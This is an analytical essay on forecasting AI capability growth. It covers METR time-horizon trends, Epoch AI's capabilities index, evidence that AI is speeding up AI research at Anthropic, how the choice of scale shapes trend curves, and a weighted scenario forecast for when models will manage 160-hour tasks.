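In a related argument, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor write in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that they expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as the electric motor did. They call electricity and the internet normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. The essay distinguishes between inventing a method, building products with it, and spreading those products through the economy. The last stage is slow because firms have to reorganise, workers have to learn, and regulators want evidence where mistakes are dangerous.

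Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans compared large AI models with print, markets and bureaucracies in *Large AI Models Are Cultural and Social Technologies* (2025). A market price condenses what millions of buyers and sellers know into one number, and a bureaucracy condenses people's lives into the categories on a form. Both lose a lot of detail, but they let people use knowledge that nobody could gather alone. A language model does something similar with the text people have written. On this view, a model is not an individual mind getting smarter, so a chart of AI approaching the level of a human brain measures the wrong thing.

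Ted Underwood, a literary scholar who combines these two ideas, points out that a cultural technology can be a major one. Language vastly increased people's ability to coordinate and pass on what they had learned, and he regards generative models as another such step change.

These arguments are mostly about AI's effects on society. They are compatible with very rapid growth in capabilities, because slow adoption does not necessarily slow research. The more serious challenge to the historical comparison is that AI can do research. Printing presses helped spread ideas for better presses, but people had to come up with those ideas. If AI does a large part of the work that improves AI, that may be a structural break.

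Computers have helped engineers design better computers for decades, though, and the historical trend already includes that help. AI causes a structural break only if it speeds up research much more than earlier software did. The delays that Narayanan and Kapoor describe should also be short in AI laboratories, since the people who build a new model can use it immediately.

### An index of AI progress since the early days

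Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, compared AI's long-run output with the resources that went into it. The number of papers and patents doubled about every ten years, while the available computing doubled about every two. To explain this ratio of five to one, they used a standard formula from economics:

Y = A × K^0.2 × L^0.8

Here Y is research output, K is computing, L is the number of people in relevant occupations, and A is productivity. If K doubles every two years while L and A stay constant, Y grows by a factor of 2^0.2, or about 1.15, every two years, and so doubles every ten years.

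Douglas and Verstyuk based the exponents on income shares rather than fitting them to the history of AI, which makes the match with the data more impressive. In economic theory, an input's exponent equals its share of the income from production, and about 80% of the value added by American research organisations goes to their employees. But the match is exact only if the number of researchers stays constant. If that number grows by 3% a year, output doubles every 7.5 years, unless researchers are also becoming less productive.

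The formula fits what AI systems can do less well. Douglas and Verstyuk built an index of the best results on 8,858 combinations of a task and a dataset, much as a stock index combines the prices of many shares. It doubled every 2.5 to 3 years. They attribute the mismatch to AI's growing share of the world's computing. The revenue of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, was equivalent to 3% of American investment in computer equipment in 2010 and 18% in 2022. They also cite a study which found that the computing used to train a landmark AI model doubled every 18 months from 1952 to 2010 and every six months from 2010 to 2022. With a six-month doubling time, the formula gives output that doubles every 2.5 years, close to the growth of the index.

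The index also rises when researchers add new tasks, so it partly measures how busy they are. It has only 14 yearly observations. Still, the formula is useful for thinking about a structural break. If machines took over research, computing would do the work that L now stands for, and its exponent would rise. If computing doubles every two years, raising its exponent from 0.5 to 1 would shorten the doubling time of output from four years to two.

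### The slopes since 2019

METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, measures progress by the length of the tasks they complete. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to an AI system and fits an S-curve to the system's success rate, which is lower on tasks that take people longer. The system's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks hard enough to take a professional two hours, which the AI usually finishes several times faster.

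METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives three doubling times for this horizon: 196 days for models since 2019 (3.6-fold growth a year), 131 days for models since 2023 (7-fold), and 89 days for models since 2024 (17-fold). The last estimate is based on few models, so part of the acceleration may be noise.

The choice of tasks also changes the slope. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days on METR's previous set of tasks and 131 days on the new one. The new set lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for the later GPT-5 by 55%, which made the line steeper. It had 31 tasks that take a person at least eight hours, but METR had measured the human time for only five of them and estimated the rest.

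A forecast by the METR researcher Ajeya Cotra shows how quickly AI progress can outpace such a trend. On 14 January 2026, the longest measured horizon was about five hours. The trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, and she raised her median forecast to 24 hours because recent growth might have been faster. Less than two months later, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported that a new model had reached about 12 hours, and she considered her forecast much too conservative. The 95% interval for that model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because the test had too few tasks that were hard for it. METR has warned since May 2026 that it cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with these tasks, so the tasks cannot show whether 24 hours was too low.

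METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that required judgement. When models designed new tests of AI, METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised by the results.

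One likely reason for the difference is reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. It has driven gains in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. As Newsroom America notes, it is harder to apply to tasks where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, such as choosing a new research direction.

| Measure | Period | Doubling time |
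|---|---|---|
| AI papers and patents | Long run | 10 years |
| Available computing | Long run | 2 years |
| Index of AI benchmark results | Recent decades | 2.5–3 years |
| Computing used to train landmark models | 1952–2010 | 18 months |
| Computing used to train landmark models | 2010–2022 | 6 months |
| METR's 50% time horizon | Since 2019 | 6.4 months |
| METR's 50% time horizon | Since 2023 | 4.3 months |
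| METR's 50% time horizon | Since 2024 | 2.9 months |

The doubling times get shorter towards the bottom of the table, but this does not prove that AI progress has accelerated. The rows measure different things, and a doubling of papers is not equivalent to a doubling of task length. The same growth can also have different doubling times depending on how it is measured. If the side of a square doubles every two years, its area doubles every year. Only the rows that repeat a measure over different periods are direct evidence of acceleration.

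### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index. It assigns each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, and assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-curve as the model's capability rises past the benchmark's difficulty. The index is measured in points, so it has no natural doubling time, but its slope over time can show whether progress has sped up.

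Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, which METR used in the most direct study so far of whether AI is speeding up AI research. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees, and reviewed internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models had gained points 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

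METR tentatively guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. In that case, Anthropic would have sped up only about 1.2-fold without AI's help. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR also saw no obvious bottleneck that would keep the acceleration from continuing over the next year.

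This is good evidence of a faster pace, but the size of the increase is uncertain. Other reasonable ways to analyse the same data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. The data mostly concern tasks with clear answers, where AI has improved fastest. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR arrived at AI's share.

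Part of the faster pace may also be a single jump. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), by an anonymous LessWrong user, redraws METR's graph and finds that it fits a jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a larger kind of model, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. The printing press gave European book production a similar jump in level. A forecaster who accepts dprkay's version should expect somewhat less acceleration in future, but still some, because the slope is steeper after the jump.

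Other readers drew stronger conclusions. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without needing people, less than a year away. AI would have to go from helping researchers to replacing them, a change the index does not measure. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 using access to the model in September, and thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research, but was unsure.

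There are also reasons to expect such a feedback loop to stall. Erdil (2025) argues in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* that AI researchers need real-world data and computing power for experiments, as well as ideas. If the number of AI researchers rose a thousandfold while the computing power for experiments stayed the same, most of them would be waiting to run experiments. He gave a 10% chance that, within a decade, algorithms would improve ten times as fast for at least a few months while the world's stock of computing power no more than doubled. METR's estimate is far below tenfold, so it does not refute his forecast, but it is some evidence against his expectation that progress would not accelerate much until AI had automated a large part of the economy.

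### What a century of data adds

Direct measures of AI progress are clearly better than the history of printing or computing for forecasting next year's models. The longer record is useful for estimating how long the recent pace can last.

Training compute, the clearest example, grew about fourfold a year from 2010 to 2022. If a dollar buys twice as much computing every two years, cheaper chips increase training compute only 1.4-fold a year, so developers have to provide the remaining factor of 2.8, mainly by spending more. If the largest training run costs $1 billion today and its cost keeps growing 2.8-fold a year, it will reach 1% of the world's annual output in about seven years and all of it in a little over eleven. The recent trend in training compute therefore has to slow within about a decade, unless chips start to improve much faster or AI makes the economy grow much faster. The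 limit may come sooner, because the price-performance of AI chips took longer than two years to double after 2015.

The long record also gives a rough idea of how often growth rates change. Nordhaus's data on computing after 1945 contain five changes from one decade to the next. In two of them, the doubling time changed by a factor of more than 1.5, lengthening once and shortening once. That suggests a 40% chance per decade, or about 14% in any three-year period if the chance is spread evenly over the years. Five cases are very few, but this estimate is a better starting point than assuming that the trend can't break.

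### How the scale shapes the curve

People often disagree about whether AI progress is exponential because they measure it on different scales. Suppose a system's odds of completing a task (its chance of success divided by its chance of failure) start at 1 to 16 and double every six months.

| Year | Odds of success | Log-odds (base 2) | Accuracy | Chance of ten successes in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
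| 0 | 1:16 | −4 | 6% | almost 0 |
| 1 | 1:4 | −2 | 20% | almost 0 |
| 2 | 1:1 | 0 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 4:1 | 2 | 80% | 11% |
| 4 | 16:1 | 4 | 94% | 55% |
| 5 | 64:1 | 6 | 98% | 86% |

The odds grow exponentially, so their logarithm, the log-odds, rises linearly, by two a year. Accuracy follows an S-curve, rising from 6% to 50% to 94% in four years. These columns show the same progress on different scales.

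A forecaster who sees only part of the accuracy column can easily go wrong. In the first year accuracy more than triples, and extending that growth gives over 200% in year 3. Between years 1 and 3 it rises by 30 points a year, which suggests a perfect score before year 4. In the year after year 4, the number of mistakes falls to about a quarter of what it was, but accuracy gains only about 4 points, so progress seems to have almost stopped.

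The last column shows why the scale matters. A job that requires ten successes in a row almost always fails in year 2 and usually succeeds in year 5. An employer who needs the whole job done would see the ability appear suddenly, even though the log-odds rose steadily.

A steady rise in Epoch AI's index and a steady doubling of METR's time horizon can describe the same progress, because both groups fit S-curves to success rates. If doubling a task's length halves the odds that an AI completes it, then each doubling of the time horizon doubles the odds on every task. When the horizon grows exponentially, the log-odds of success therefore rise in a straight line.

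A forecaster can choose a scale by how regular the past trend is on it and how much it matters for the decision at hand. On data up to March 2025, METR found that an exponential fitted its time horizons much better than a straight line or a hyperbolic curve. It did not fit an S-curve to the horizon itself, because growth had shown no sign of slowing and small changes in the data would have produced very different ceilings. But someone deciding whether to let an AI work unsupervised will care more about its failure rate than about the length of tasks it completes half the time.

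### Which point on the line matters?

Even a perfect forecast of an index doesn't show when AI will gain a particular ability. If Anyone Builds It's *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?* makes this argument with perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts text. Researchers can forecast perplexity quite well, but they could only find out which perplexity corresponds to which level of chess skill by training a model and having it play.

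Better measures have the same problem. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, not even the two at the top of its index, so a top ranking does not yet mean that a model can do this kind of work as well as a competent employee.

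Data from inside AI companies also show a gap between benchmarks and real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared task lengths inferred from benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google used AI in their own research. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If METR's horizon doubles every 131 days, a 33-fold gap corresponds to about 1.8 years of progress. A constant gap would only delay the forecast, but Naam found that the gap was growing.

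Part of the gap may come from tasks that nobody could complete as described. METR removes unclear tasks from its tests, but real work includes many of them. Suppose that 15% of a company's tasks are impossible. To succeed on 80% of all tasks, a model has to complete 94% of the possible ones. In the example above, going from 80% to 94% takes a fourfold rise in the odds of success, so this could account for a factor of about 4 in task length, leaving a factor of about 8. Real work also requires people to know the history of a project and to deal with colleagues, and METR has found that AI does worse on messier tasks.

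One way to avoid the threshold problem is to extrapolate a measure closer to the final outcome, as Erdil did with Nvidia's revenue. He estimated that people worldwide earn about $20 trillion a year from work they could do remotely, and assumed that AI would have automated this work once Nvidia's revenue reached that amount. At the recent exponential rate, Nvidia would get there in seven or eight years. But since early 2023 its annualized revenue had grown linearly, by about $20 billion each quarter, and at that pace it would take centuries. Erdil expected something in between, with a median of about 20 years. His threshold has a reason behind it, but the date depends heavily on the choice of curve.

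### Trusting a trend without knowing its cause

The best argument for extrapolating an unexplained trend is that it may depend on many causes that nobody could list. If the trend has survived several changes in methods and machines, those causes are probably still at work. *If Anyone Builds It* is sceptical of predicted dates for superhuman AI, but accepts that a trend that has been steady for many years often stays steady for another year or two.

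Theories of how AI works have also misled people. Erdil cites a well-known 2013 paper in which the economist Carl Frey and the machine-learning researcher Michael Osborne tried to work out which jobs computers could take over. They reasoned that a programmer would have to write a procedure for every situation a machine might face. Neural networks then learned to do many things that nobody knew how to write down. Erdil presents this as a failure of extrapolation, but it was equally a failure of reasoning from a mechanism. Frey and Osborne had a clear account of how software worked, and then the technology changed.

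The best reply is that an unexplained trend ends without warning. Internet companies' revenue roughly doubled every year from 1990 to 2000, rising from less than $1 billion to $800 billion. Growth then slowed about tenfold, and Erdil estimates that revenue has doubled at most twice since, after inflation. A forecaster in 2000 would have had ten years of regular data, covering more doublings than many AI trends do today.

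Knowing the mechanism behind a trend can also help forecasters judge when it will end. The LessWrong post *METR Time Horizons* argues that growth in time horizons sped up from about threefold to about tenfold a year because developers expanded reinforcement learning. It predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once this training takes up a sizeable share of all computing. A share that has grown 50-fold, from 1% to 50%, cannot do so again. This is a good use of a mechanism because it gives a reason for the slowdown and a rough date, and later data could prove it wrong.

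Demanding a mechanism does not settle the forecast, because some plausible mechanisms would slow progress and others would speed it up. Reinforcement learning may run out of room to grow, while AI systems that do research may accelerate everything. Attaching numbers to these mechanisms does not always help. Erdil once estimated the chance of finding an algorithm as good as the brain's by assuming that the search needs between 10^30 and 10^45 operations, with each power of ten equally likely. Growth in computing would cover three of those fifteen powers by 2030, which gives a 20% chance. But nobody knows the right upper limit, and lowering it to 10^36 would raise the estimate to 50%.

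The trend deserves more weight than any of these theories in forecasts of a year or two. For longer forecasts, the theories are most useful for estimating how likely the trend is to break and whether progress would then speed up or slow down. This is less ambitious than predicting a date, and it does not require knowing the full cause of the trend.

### Combining the evidence

A forecaster can put these pieces together in five steps.

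1. Name the ability that matters, such as completing a month-long research project, and decide which level of the measured quantity would show it. If that is uncertain, use at least two levels.
2. Estimate the recent slope and the longer-run slope on the same measure and the same scale.
3. Split the recent growth into causes, and check how long each can last. Spending cannot outgrow the economy for long.
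4. Give probabilities to a faster pace, the recent pace, a return to the longer-run pace, and a serious slowdown. Start from how often past trends broke, then adjust for direct evidence.
5. Calculate the date in each case, and widen the result for ordinary random variation with the random-walk formula.

Suppose models now complete 80% of benchmark tasks that take a person eight hours, and the forecaster wants to know when they will complete 80% of those that take 160 hours. That requires a 20-fold increase, or 4.3 doublings. If real tasks are harder by Naam's factor of 33, it requires 9.4 doublings. The table's weights are only illustrative. The chance of a break is higher than the 14% from Nordhaus's data because METR has found signs of acceleration and spending on training may hit a limit.

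| Case | Weight | Doubling time | Years to reach 160 hours on benchmarks | Years to reach 160 hours in real work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI research doubles the pace | 20% | 66 days | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| Pace since 2023 continues | 35% | 131 days | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| Pace since 2019 returns | 30% | 196 days | 2.3 | 5.0 |
| Serious slowdown | 15% | 1 year | 4.3 | 9.4 |

Before allowing for random variation, the chance of reaching the goal within three years is 85% on benchmarks and 20% in real work. A forecaster who gives the two cases equal weight gets about 53%. Doubling the weight on faster AI research, and taking that weight from the pace since 2023, raises the estimate to about 63%. Finding out whether benchmark results carry over to real work would change the estimate far more, to either 85% or 20%. The forecaster would therefore learn more from a good record of completed projects than from another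 year of data on the trend.
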